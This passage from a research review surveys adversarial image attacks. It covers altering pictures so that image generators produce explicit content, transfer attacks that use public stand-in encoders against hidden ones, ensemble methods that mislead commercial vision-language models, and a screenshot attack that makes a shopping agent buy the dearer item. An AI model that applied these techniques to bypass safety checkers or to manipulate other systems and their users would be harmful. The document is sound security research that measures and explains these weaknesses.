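For Kolors at a weight of 1.00, correction raises NudeNet's rate from 69.9 per cent and the checker's from 77.0 per cent to about 82 per cent each, so their disagreement comes from missed pictures. The correction does not close the gap for SDXL with its grid adapter, where NudeNet's rate rises from 54.5 to 59 per cent and the checker's from 95.8 to 99 per cent. That system produced low-quality pictures under attack, which both detectors handle poorly. The checker tends to place abstract pictures near unsafe concepts, while NudeNet misses body parts that are small or badly drawn. The true rate for this system is probably between the two figures.

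For every system, NudeNet's rates were slightly lower at a weight of 1.00 than at 0.75. Chen and colleagues suggest that a high weight weakens the effect of the words in the text prompt that ask for good quality, and that NudeNet then misses more. This can only be part of the reason, because at a weight of 1.00 NudeNet still flagged at least 98.8 per cent of the pictures made directly from the target. The high weight must have harmed the outputs from altered paintings in particular.

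### Smaller budgets

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that projected gradient descent can leave visible noise in flat areas, such as a plain background. An attacker who wants strangers to use the altered picture therefore has a reason to keep the perturbation below 8/255. Chen and colleagues repeated the text-to-image tests at 4/255 and 2/255. The table shows the results at a weight of 1.00, with the safety checker's percentage first and NudeNet's second.

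| Generator and adapter type | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, global | 55.5 / 25.0 | 89.2 / 58.6 | 95.3 / 81.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, grid | 49.2 / 12.2 | 85.5 / 40.2 | 94.6 / 70.6 |
| SDXL, global | 42.0 / 8.3 | 70.7 / 33.3 | 85.1 / 54.1 |
| SDXL, grid | 45.9 / 13.7 | 76.7 / 31.4 | 95.8 / 54.5 |
| Kolors, grid | 20.7 / 5.6 | 43.7 / 29.5 | 77.0 / 69.9 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, halving the perturbation budget to 4/255 slightly reduced the share of outputs flagged by the checker, but reduced the share flagged by NudeNet considerably more. At 2/255, the checker still flagged between a fifth and just over half of the outputs, which could be enough for the attacker in the three-party scenario. The steady rise with the budget is also a useful check on the experiment, since a working attack should succeed more often when it can change the image more.

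### A system with a second route for the picture

The virtual try-on model IDM-VTON tests whether the attack works when the public encoder is not the only route for the image, because it also passes the garment photograph through a private texture network. The safety checker flagged 83.3 per cent of the outputs for altered garments, compared with 87.2 per cent for the target itself and 5.4 per cent for unaltered garments. NudeNet found exposed body parts in 56.2 per cent, compared with 93.6 per cent for the target and 0.2 per cent for unaltered garments. The texture network did not prevent the attack by either measure, but the wider gap from the target in NudeNet's figures could mean that it weakened the attack, perhaps because it still passed on the details of an ordinary garment.

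### Why direction matters more than length

With a global adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, cosine similarity and mean squared error were equally effective choices for the distance D. With grid adapters, which read a separate vector for each patch, cosine similarity was clearly better. On Kolors at a weight of 1.00, cosine similarity got 77.0 per cent of outputs flagged, compared with 31.6 per cent for squared error.

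To find out why, Chen and colleagues made 100 altered images for each system and measured how close they came to the target by squared error and cosine similarity. On the grid adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the cosine version of the attack ended closer by both measures, so it was easier to optimise. On Kolors, the squared-error version reached a lower squared error (0.676 against 0.771) but also a lower cosine similarity (0.440 against 0.662), and it did much worse at producing unsafe output. Squared error was therefore the wrong objective for attacking Kolors.

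This can happen because squared distance mixes direction with length:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos(u, v)

Suppose the target vector v has length 10. A vector of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to v has a squared distance of 80 from v, while a vector of length 5 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 has a squared distance of 75. An attacker who minimises squared error would choose the shorter vector, even though its direction is further from that of v. If the adapter's output depends mainly on direction, the shorter vector is the worse choice. Chen and colleagues found earlier that cosine similarity between grid features tracks the similarity of pictures more closely than squared error does. This supports the explanation, although they did not test the effect of length separately.

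The attack worked without a perfect match. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the altered pictures reached an average cosine similarity of 0.898 with a global adapter and only 0.636 with a grid adapter, but the checker flagged about 95 per cent of the outputs in both cases.

### When a closer match does not help

The attacker can also use a text as the target, because CLIP places texts and pictures in the same space. Adversarial Illusions, an earlier attack, aligns a picture with a text. Chen and colleagues tried this on the two global adapters at a weight of 1.00. The checker flagged 93.5 per cent of outputs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, nearly as many as with a target picture, but only 38.1 per cent on SDXL, compared with 85.1 per cent with a target picture. Attackers cannot use a text target on grid adapters, because the text embedding has a different size from the patch vectors.

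Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, offer a possible explanation for the weaker result. Encoders of this kind put pictures and texts in separate regions of the shared space, so pulling a picture's embedding towards a text can also pull it out of the region where pictures normally lie. A generator that learned from pictures may then handle it badly. They added a term that counteracts this:

maximise cos(f(x′), v) + λ · (v − f(x′)) · g

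Here v is the embedding of the target text, and g is the unit vector pointing from the average image embedding to the average text embedding. A larger λ makes the attack keep the altered image's embedding more strongly on the image side.

Their attacker also has only the encoder, ImageBind, which handles six kinds of data. For each of 100 pictures, a generator made a new picture from the altered embedding, and they checked whether the target was among the ten most likely of 1,000 classes for the new picture. When the altered embedding reached a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the target, the ordinary attack succeeded for 69 per cent of the pictures and the new one for 82 per cent. At 0.7, the figures were 81 and 90 per cent. Against a system that writes captions, the ordinary attack's success rate fell from 48 to 45 per cent as the similarity rose from 0.6 to 0.7.

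Everything after the encoder does follow the embedding, but these results show that a single similarity score does not fully describe where the embedding is. An image target avoids part of this problem because its embedding already lies among those of other pictures, which probably helped Chen and colleagues. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Sawai and Zhou used a budget of 32/255, four times that of Chen and colleagues, and chose harmless everyday classes as targets. They also tested the effect of compression, which Chen and colleagues did not. Saving the altered pictures as JPEGs at quality 75 lowered the best captioning result from 56 to 35 per cent for the new attack and from 48 to 31 per cent for the ordinary one. Neither attack had been designed to withstand compression.

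A high similarity score is also weak evidence that an attack has done more than raise that score. Yang and Zhou ran altered pictures through an independent classifier and found essentially no relation, for standard CLIP, between how much an attack raised the similarity and how strongly the classifier detected the target. Studies of attacks on generators therefore need to examine the generated pictures, as both Chen and colleagues and Sawai and Zhou did.

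### Face adapters with two encoders

Chen and colleagues describe the projection in a mixed face adapter as

P(e, c) = M(e) + s · R(e, c)

where e is the face embedding, c stands for the CLIP features, and M and R are small networks. The setting s, called the structural scale, determines how much the CLIP features count. At s = 0 the face embedding controls the result alone.

Each encoder was attacked separately, with a frightening comic-book face as the target. The table shows the generated face's similarity to the target on the face-recognition measure, where higher values mean a more successful attack.

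| Face adapter | Unaltered face | Attack on CLIP | Attack on the face network | Target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| SDXL | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Kolors | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

On the first two systems, attacking CLIP had almost no effect because the face network still recognised the original person. Attacking the face network worked nearly as well as submitting the target image. On Kolors, CLIP was the better encoder to attack, though neither attack was very effective.

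Much of this pattern comes from the settings. Chen and colleagues set s to 0.1 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL to increase the influence of the face network. They left it at the default of 1.0 on Kolors because lower values gave unacceptable pictures. When they raised s on Stable Diffusion 1.5, attacks on CLIP became more effective and attacks on the face network became less effective, while results on SDXL changed very little. An attacker who does not know the setting could therefore choose the wrong encoder.

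An attacker can largely solve this problem by altering the image to attack both encoders at once. Because both are public, the second encoder increases the computation the attack requires but doesn't prevent any part of it. The second encoder would offer more protection if the provider kept it private.

### Why a more faithful adapter is more exposed

An altered picture can have at most the effect that the target picture would have had. If the adapter fails to reproduce the target, it will also fail when given an altered picture with a similar embedding. Chen and colleagues conclude that the threat grows with the adapter's fidelity, which providers try to improve.

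The clearest example comes from three other systems that take image prompts through CLIP. With altered paintings, the safety checker flagged 98.3 per cent of outputs from Stable Diffusion Image Variations but only 10.6 per cent from T2I-Adapter-Style. The second rate was low because T2I-Adapter-Style reproduces image prompts poorly, and even when given the target itself, it produced flagged pictures only 12.0 per cent of the time. The attack still gave users the wrong picture, as the CLIP similarity between the system's outputs and the original paintings fell from 0.74 to about 0.52.

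Chen and colleagues suspect that the Kolors face adapter works badly for inpainting because it was trained with the main Kolors model and not the inpainting version. With an ordinary human face as the target, the inpainting output's similarity to the target face was 0.25 when they submitted the target directly and 0.13 when they submitted a picture altered against CLIP. The same adapter is more faithful in text-to-image generation, where the figures were 0.54 and 0.33.

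The rate of flagged pictures from the target itself is only an approximate upper limit for the attack. A third system, Stable Diffusion unCLIP, produced flagged pictures slightly more often from altered paintings (60.0 per cent) than from the target (56.0 per cent). Grid adapters reproduce a picture more closely than global ones, but this does not always make the attack more effective. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a weight of 1.00, NudeNet flagged 70.6 per cent of outputs with the grid adapter and 81.4 per cent with the global one. A grid's hundreds of patch vectors are harder to match within the same budget than a single embedding.

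### AdvI2I and access to the diffusion model

Without an adapter, an attacker may need access to much more of the system. In *AdvI2I*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2024) attacked editors based on Stable Diffusion that take the picture through the image autoencoder and the instruction as text. They trained a network to add the alteration instead of optimising each picture separately. During training, they compared the latent that the editor produced from an altered picture and a harmless instruction with the latent it would have produced from an instruction pointing towards unsafe content. The attacker needed the diffusion model's weights because the gradients had to pass through it.

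At a budget of 64/255, a quarter of the full range, AdvI2I produced unsafe output in 81.5 per cent of trials on InstructPix2Pix and 82.5 per cent on a Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting model. Zeng and colleagues also report 76.5 per cent at 32/255 on the same kind of content, although Chen and colleagues describe the attack as needing at least 64/255. The smaller budget is still four times that of the encoder-only attack. AdvI2I takes extra work to train, but the finished network can alter a new picture in a single pass. On pictures outside its training set, it succeeded in 68.5 per cent of trials on InstructPix2Pix and 76.0 per cent on the inpainting model.

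Zeng and colleagues also attacked the autoencoder alone, succeeding in just 19.0 and 41.5 per cent of trials on the two editors. The success of an encoder-only attack thus depends heavily on which encoder it targets. In these editors, the text still determines much of the output's meaning, whereas in an adapter the CLIP embedding carries the meaning of the image prompt.

There is no direct comparison of the two attacks on the same system. Chen and colleagues did not have access to the code for AdvI2I's network, so they estimated its maximum success rate by giving generators an unsafe text embedding directly. The checker flagged 79.2 per cent of outputs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 42.0 per cent on SDXL, compared with 95.3 and 85.1 per cent for the encoder-only attack through global adapters. This comparison is rough at best, because the embedding came from a different method and AdvI2I was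 built for image-editing models. The differences in access and budget are better established than any difference in success rate.

AdvI2I's results on other models are further evidence that a generator's abilities limit an attack. Pictures made for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting model succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials on version 2.1 and 74.0 per cent on an inpainting version of FLUX.1, but only 34.0 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.0. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the filtering of explicit pictures from that model's training data, which would leave it less able to draw what the attacker wanted.

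### Evidence from newer generators

No other group appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' experiments, and the newest generators in those experiments date from 2024. The closest tests on later systems come from research on protective noise, where the aim is to spoil an edit or imitation and any kind of failure in the output counts as success.

The basic method is easy to apply to newer editors. *Copying As Defense* (2026) applies PhotoGuard, an older method, to FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit. PhotoGuard uses only the autoencoder, and alters a picture to minimise the distance between its latent and that of a plain grey picture. Whether this is enough depends on the generator's other inputs.

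Long, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Immune2V*, tested alterations to pictures given to Wan, a model that turns a picture into a video. Wan sends the picture through a video autoencoder, which supplies structure, and an image encoder, which supplies meaning alongside the text prompt. Long and colleagues had to disrupt both routes to cause lasting damage. When they targeted only the autoencoder, the damage faded after the first moments of the video, because the model fills the remaining frames of its input with zeros and the later parts of the latent barely depend on the altered frame. A text prompt that matched the picture also pulled the generation back towards the undamaged version at each denoising step.

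Attacking only the part that supplies meaning has worked better on recent image editors. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiE-VL*, altered pictures using only a public vision-language model, then gave the same files to Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. Both editors use such a model to interpret the picture and the instruction, and both also receive the picture through an autoencoder. On 200 editing tasks, instruction-following scores were lower than with the best competing protection, by 80.7 per cent on Step1X-Edit and 71.6 per cent on Qwen-Image-Edit. The second route through the autoencoder did not prevent the edits from failing.

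This makes it plausible that the weakness Chen and colleagues found extends beyond CLIP adapters, but Zhao and colleagues solved an easier problem. They pushed the model's internal representations away from those of the original picture, in any direction that worked. An attacker who wants particular content has to reach a specific region of the embedding space, and the autoencoder would still supply the generator with the original's appearance.

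## Public encoders as stand-ins for a hidden one

If a provider hides its encoder h, an attacker can still run Chen and colleagues' attack on a public stand-in f. The attacker reduces the distance between f(x′) and f(x*), but the system's output depends on the distance between h(x′) and h(x*), which the attacker cannot compute. The attack's success depends on how much the two encoders have in common and how well the attacker avoids relying on features that only f has.

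### Why an altered picture can mislead a second encoder

In the earlier white-box example, moving every pixel value by 8/255 in the helpful direction raised the similarity to the target by about 0.47. Suppose the attacker takes the directions from a stand-in, and 55 per cent of them are also helpful for the hidden encoder. Helpful changes then outnumber harmful ones by ten percentage points, so the similarity in the hidden encoder rises by about 0.047. This is a tenth of the white-box effect, but around forty times the typical effect of random changes. Doubling the budget to 16/255 doubles the increase, which helps explain why most transfer studies use the larger budget.

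Two encoders can share helpful directions because their training rewarded the same distinctions. To match pictures with texts from the web, both have to distinguish bicycles from armchairs, and spokes are good evidence of a bicycle in any architecture. Adding a faint trace of spokes to a picture can therefore raise its similarity to a bicycle in both encoders. Other helpful directions exist in only one encoder because they depend on its random starting weights or on details such as the size of the patches into which it divides a picture. A change that relies on those directions has little effect on other encoders.

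Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured how much public CLIP encoders have in common with the vision encoders of two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They ran 1,000 captioned photographs through the networks and compared the features with centred kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X and Y holds one network's features for one picture, with the average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high score means the two networks largely agree on which pictures are alike, even if their features have different lengths. Some pairs, such as CLIP-G/14 and InternVL-3.5, were most similar shortly before the final layer.

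This fits the idea that the last layer serves each network's training task, while earlier layers hold features that many networks use. The evidence is only a correlation, and some similarity is expected because LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder. Outsiders can't make the same measurement on a closed model.

### Ensembles of stand-ins

An attacker can also use several stand-ins at once, called an ensemble, and look for one altered picture that misleads them all:

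minimise Σₖ wₖ · [1 − cos(fₖ(x′), fₖ(x*))]

Here fₖ is the k-th stand-in, wₖ is its weight, and the perturbation budget is the same as before. Suppose each encoder's slope for a pixel has a shared part of size 1 and a private part of size 3 with a random sign. Averaging over nine encoders leaves the shared part at 1 but shrinks the private part to about 1, because the average of independent values with random signs shrinks with the square root of their number. In real encoders, the private parts are partly correlated, so the actual gain is smaller.

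Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*. They altered 100 pictures to match randomly chosen text labels, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted a success when the target encoder placed the picture closer to the chosen label than to any other. ImageBind adds further kinds of data to a vision transformer (ViT) CLIP encoder, while AudioCLIP adds sound to a CLIP encoder with an older architecture, ResNet-50. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

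| Stand-in | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP, partly trained | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
| AudioCLIP, partly trained | 0 | 0 | – | 92 |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0 | 0 | 88 | – |
| Both OpenCLIP encoders | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Pictures made with one stand-in transferred to encoders with the same architecture but almost never to others. Pictures made with the ensemble appear to transfer across architectures, but the ensemble included an encoder from the same family as each of the two encoders outside it. The experiment therefore shows that one picture can mislead two families of encoders at once, but not that an ensemble helps against a third family.

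Zhang and colleagues had less success with Titan, a commercial embedding service from Amazon whose design is secret. Only 3 per cent of the pictures transferred directly. When the pictures were used as starting points for a search that queried the service, the search succeeded for 42 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent when it started from scratch.

Later ensembles combine networks trained in different ways, so that they share fewer quirks. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses three CLIP encoders; DINOv2, which was trained on images without text; and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model.

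The stand-ins can also be complete vision-language models. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) altered an expensive item's picture in a shopping screenshot so that a model asked to buy the cheapest item would choose the expensive one. With Qwen-VL as the only stand-in, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o in 13 per cent of 200 scenarios. Using Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 together raised this to 41 per cent, with similar gains on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are old models, each screenshot had just two items, and the attacker knew the page layout.

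### Adversarially trained stand-ins and the mismatched-encoder test

Adversarial training shows a network altered pictures as it learns and penalises the network when the alterations change its output. Developers use it mainly as a defence, but it also makes an encoder a better stand-in for a hidden one. Many meaningless pixel patterns move an ordinary encoder's embedding, and projected gradient descent finds these first. They have much less effect on an adversarially trained encoder, so the attacker has to add something that resembles the target, which other encoders are more likely to respond to as well.

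Chen and colleagues tested this on two generators whose encoders differed from the stand-in, ViT-H-14, which was used either in its ordinary form or after adversarial fine-tuning with a budget of 4/255. One target was SDXL with a global adapter, which uses the larger ViT-bigG-14, and the other was Kolors with a grid adapter, which uses ViT-L-14 at a higher resolution. They raised the attack's budget to 16/255, partly to make the differences easier to see, and acknowledged that the changes might then be noticeable. For the cosine version of the attack, the table lists the share flagged by Stable Diffusion's safety checker, followed by the share flagged by NudeNet.

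| Target and stand-in | Weight 0.50 | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, ordinary | 6.1 / 2.9 | 16.2 / 2.6 | 25.9 / 1.8 |
| SDXL, robust | 45.6 / 31.6 | 64.1 / 32.9 | 73.6 / 27.9 |
| Kolors, ordinary | 0.9 / 0.8 | 7.7 / 2.9 | 12.8 / 2.5 |
| Kolors, robust | 14.3 / 11.7 | 40.6 / 33.3 | 52.4 / 36.4 |

With the ordinary stand-in, the checker flagged at most 29.3 per cent, for the squared-error version on SDXL, and NudeNet flagged at most 3.9 per cent. With the robust stand-in, the checker flagged up to 73.6 per cent. An attack on SDXL's own encoder reached 85.1 per cent with half the budget. Hiding the encoder therefore made the attack more visible and less reliable, but did not stop an attacker who chose the stand-in well.

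The 73.6 per cent figure probably overstates how much explicit content the attack produced. As the weight factor on SDXL rose from 0.50 to 1.00, the share of images the checker flagged grew by 28 percentage points, while the share NudeNet flagged fell slightly. The checker tends to flag abstract pictures, so part of the increase may come from poor image quality.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a closed encoder cannot reliably protect a generator, and they expect better transfer attacks to eventually match attacks on the real encoder. Their results support the first claim well for a provider that picks a different CLIP model. But all three encoders tested belong to the CLIP family, and a company's own encoder could differ from ViT-H-14 much more than ViT-bigG-14 does. Results on closed vision-language models are better evidence for that case, because outsiders don't know which encoders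 those models use.

### What counts as success against a closed vision-language model

Most of these studies pair a source picture with an unrelated target picture, alter the source, and ask the closed model to describe the altered source and the target. A language model then scores how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1.

Jia and colleagues used 1,000 source pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and 1,000 random target photographs of everyday scenes from MSCOCO. They asked for descriptions of at most 25 words, used GPT-4o as the judge, and counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success. Nie and colleagues built their test from the same two collections but required a score above 0.5. They told the judge to focus on the main subject and ignore small differences. Scores between 0.5 and 0.7 mean that both descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective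 or detail.

Unrelated pictures rarely pass this test by accident. Chain of Attack, an older attack in Jia and colleagues' comparison, had an average success rate of 0.1 per cent across six commercial models, so false successes must be at least that rare. But an attack can count as a success even when the model's description includes much of the source picture. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a boat on top. For another altered picture, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite described a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure. Success rates also depend heavily on the threshold, and for many models they approached zero when Nie and colleagues required a score above 0.9.

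A success in this test therefore means that the model named roughly the right subject, such as sheep or a marina. The targets are ordinary photographs, and describing one breaks no rule, so the figures do not measure how often an altered picture would make a model produce harmful text.

Wrong descriptions can still matter to a user. Nie and colleagues altered 300 pictures and asked six commercial models questions about what the originals showed. Average accuracy fell from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent. More reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time without reasoning and 70 per cent with high reasoning effort. This is plausible because a model reasons from the features its encoder supplies, and more reasoning cannot easily restore information missing from those features.

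### From M-Attack to the methods of 2026

M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, set the pattern for recent attacks. The paper's title gives success rates above 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. At each step, the method takes a random crop of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size, and moves its embedding towards that of a crop from the target picture. Each region therefore has to carry some of the target's content, and the changes must work at several scales. This helps against a closed model that resizes pictures or divides them into tiles in an unknown way.

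M-Attack compares whole crops, each through a single embedding. FOA-Attack, also from 2025, additionally compares parts of the pictures. It groups the patch vectors of each picture into clusters, which might correspond to an animal, some grass and a fence, and then decides which cluster in the altered picture should move towards which cluster in the target. This is an optimal transport problem:

minimise Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(uᵢ, vⱼ))

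Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the cluster centres, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of cluster i that the method assigns to cluster j. With K clusters per picture, each row and column of P must add up to 1/K.

That last condition can be harmful. Suppose one cluster of the altered picture has a similarity of 0.8 to its best counterpart, while another, perhaps a patch of plain sky, reaches only 0.2. The condition still forces the sky to move towards something, and the result may depend on accidental similarities in one stand-in. IAU-FOA, Jia and colleagues' successor to FOA-Attack, replaces the condition with a penalty for leaving a cluster unmatched, which is proportional to that cluster's best similarity. The sky's penalty is therefore a quarter of the other cluster's.

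The attack also brightens, darkens and recolours the picture as it runs, scaling brightness by factors from a quarter to four. In a test on 100 pairs and six commercial models, the full method succeeded in 85.5 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 67.5 per cent without the changes to brightness and colour, 69.2 per cent without the matching of parts, and 81.2 per cent with the original strict condition. The first two components clearly matter. The gains from relaxing the condition and from adjusting the stand-ins' weights during the attack are small for a test with 100 pairs. The method reached 80.0 per cent with equal weights and 81.7 per cent with random weights.

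Jia and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, one step guided by optimal transport brings the hidden model closer to the target than a step that matches all parts equally. The main assumption is that the stand-in and the hidden model agree on which changes make matching parts more alike. This is close to assuming that transfer works, and they say the proof does not establish transfer for any particular closed model.

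Other methods use layers before the last one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, compare the gradient from each intermediate layer with the gradient from the final layers of the whole ensemble. They use the layers whose gradients agree best, skipping some to avoid near-duplicates, and keep only the 60 per cent of patches that already match the target best. They also start with a coarse version of the target and add detail in stages, so that the attack establishes the overall content before the fine texture.

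Nie and colleagues' O-Attack uses a block of late layers from each CLIP encoder, following their finding about where encoders resemble each other. It randomly switches off parts of the stand-ins at each step, which produces many slightly different encoders from a few. It also rewards agreement. For the similarity scores r across stand-ins and crops, it maximises

mean(r) − λ · variance(r)

so a picture that does very well on one stand-in and badly on another scores lower than one that does fairly well on both. It adds a similar term for captions of the two pictures. On six commercial models, O-Attack succeeded in 81.4 per cent of cases with three CLIP stand-ins and 82.2 per cent with four, but the rate fell to as little as 60.0 per cent with fewer than three. One picture took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

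Jia and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same 1,000 pairs with the same five stand-ins and a budget of 16/255, so the table compares the methods more fairly than their original papers do. M-Attack-v2 uses several crops per step to steady the gradient, and MPCAttack combines features from networks trained in different ways. The average also includes results for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All figures are success rates in per cent.

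| Method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack (2025) | 28.5 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 34.8 |
| FOA-Attack (2025) | 35.0 | 58.1 | 34.0 | 39.7 |
| M-Attack-v2 (2026) | 45.4 | 72.3 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| MPCAttack (2026) | 45.3 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 58.9 |
| IAU-FOA (2026) | 69.6 | 82.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

M-Attack does far worse here than its paper's title suggests. This is probably partly because the models tested here are newer, but the tests may also have used different success criteria, so the drop does not measure how much more robust the models have become.

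### Results on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer commercial models. They again used 1,000 pairs per model, a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o as the judge and a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
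| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the differences between the companies' models are real for this set of pictures. The cause is unknown, but the encoders in the GPT-5.6 models may have less in common with CLIP, or the models may process pictures differently before encoding them. Newer models were not always harder to mislead. IAU-FOA did worse on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5 and worse on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Opus 4.8, but better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

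Figures from different studies are much less comparable. M-Attack-v2 succeeded on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 50.6 per cent of the time in Jia and colleagues' test and 66.7 per cent in Nie and colleagues'. Nie and colleagues used a slightly stricter threshold, which should have lowered their figure, and gave the attack fewer stand-ins. The choice of pictures probably accounts for some of the gap. Even within Jia and colleagues' study, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0 per cent on six models with 1,000 pairs and 85.5 per cent on the same models with the 100 pairs used in the component tests. Rival methods also scored about ten points higher on the smaller set. O-Attack's 77.2 per cent on GPT-5.4 is therefore weak evidence that it beats IAU-FOA, which reached 67.2 per cent on that model in the other study.

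Transfer is harder at the smaller budgets that suit the three-party attack. In Nie and colleagues' tests on six commercial models, O-Attack's average fell from 81.4 per cent at 16/255 to 67.3 per cent at 12/255 and 47.7 per cent at 8/255. M-Attack averaged only 12.2 per cent at 8/255. Each model's figures for the two smaller budgets are whole percentages, which suggests that they come from about 100 pairs. Even so, transfer at 8/255 has gone from rare to common in about a year.

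These pictures also survive compression fairly well. Saving them as JPEGs at quality 75 reduced IAU-FOA's average from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent, whereas the same setting eliminated more than a third of the successes of Sawai and Zhou's attack. Changes that work across many encoders, scales and brightness levels probably depend less on exact pixel values. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced IAU-FOA's average to 60.5 per cent.

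### Image attacks that did not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues got a very different result in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They tested more than 40 open vision-language models with pictures meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Each picture worked on the model or models used to make it but had little or no effect on others. Transfer was no better between models that shared a vision encoder or a language model.

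Transfer was partly successful only between models with identical starting points and slightly different training data, and between successive checkpoints of the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues then considerably improved transfer to a chosen model by attacking a larger ensemble of models very similar to it. Later research has also proposed ways to make such images transfer better.

Both results can be true because the two kinds of attack require different things of the hidden model. An attack on the description moves the picture's features towards those of sheep. It has to mislead only the encoder, and encoders have a lot in common. The attacker relies on the rest of the system to work normally, since every competent vision-language model has learned to recognise and describe sheep.

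No ordinary picture means "comply with any request", so the attack has to find features that push one particular language model, through its projection network, into behaviour its developers trained it to avoid. Nothing in a second model's training gives those features the same effect. Even when the second model shares the encoder and receives the same features, its projection network and language model can respond to them differently, which explains why sharing an encoder did not help in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

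The explanation is plausible, but no study discussed here has tested it directly by using the same stand-ins, budget and hidden models for both goals. Qian and Kang's shopping attack aimed at a specific action and still transferred in 35 to 41 per cent of scenarios, which suggests that the two goals are not sharply distinct. However, the models would choose one of the two products even without an attack, and the attack also changed how the encoder represented the product.

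Image generators resemble the first case more than the second, because an adapter is designed to follow the image prompt. The attacker does not have to overcome a trained refusal in the generator, although a filter may still block the result. Schaeffer and colleagues' negative result therefore gives a provider of such a generator little reassurance, and Chen and colleagues' mismatched-encoder test is more relevant.

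### Private encoders with public parents

A provider that downloads an encoder and trains it further has a private encoder with a public parent. Such an encoder is exposed as long as the extra training has not changed it much. Suppose that all embeddings have length one and that the training moved none of the relevant ones by more than η. Then

‖h(x′) − h(x*)‖ ≤ ‖f(x′) − f(x*)‖ + 2η

where f is now the parent and h the private encoder. If the attack reached a cosine similarity of 0.90 on the parent, the distance there is about 0.45. With η = 0.1, the distance in the private encoder is at most 0.65, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.79.

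Larger changes to the encoder do not necessarily protect it. If training rotated all embeddings together, each would move a long way, but the altered picture would stay as close to the target as before. An encoder can also change little on ordinary pictures and a lot on altered ones, which is the goal of adversarial fine-tuning. A provider therefore can't judge its exposure by comparing the two encoders' embeddings of ordinary pictures.

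Zhang and colleagues' experiments give the best direct evidence. ImageBind kept the embedding space of the CLIP model it was built on, and adversarial images made using a related OpenCLIP encoder misled it every time. AudioCLIP's developers trained the whole network further on sound and video. Images made using OpenCLIP worked in 88 per cent of cases against a partly trained version that was probably still close to CLIP, but they did not transfer to a checkpoint from the end of training. Enough further training can therefore stop such images from transferring.

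It is unclear how much a hidden encoder must differ from the public one to be protected. Zhang and colleagues tested only these two stages, and they used text labels as targets. AudioCLIP's training merged the spaces for sound, pictures and text, so it may have changed how pictures relate to texts more than how they relate to each other. An attacker who used a target picture, as Chen and colleagues did, might have remained more successful. Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer between checkpoints of one model, which, like the AudioCLIP result, suggests that close relatives of the public model remain exposed and more distant ones are less vulnerable.

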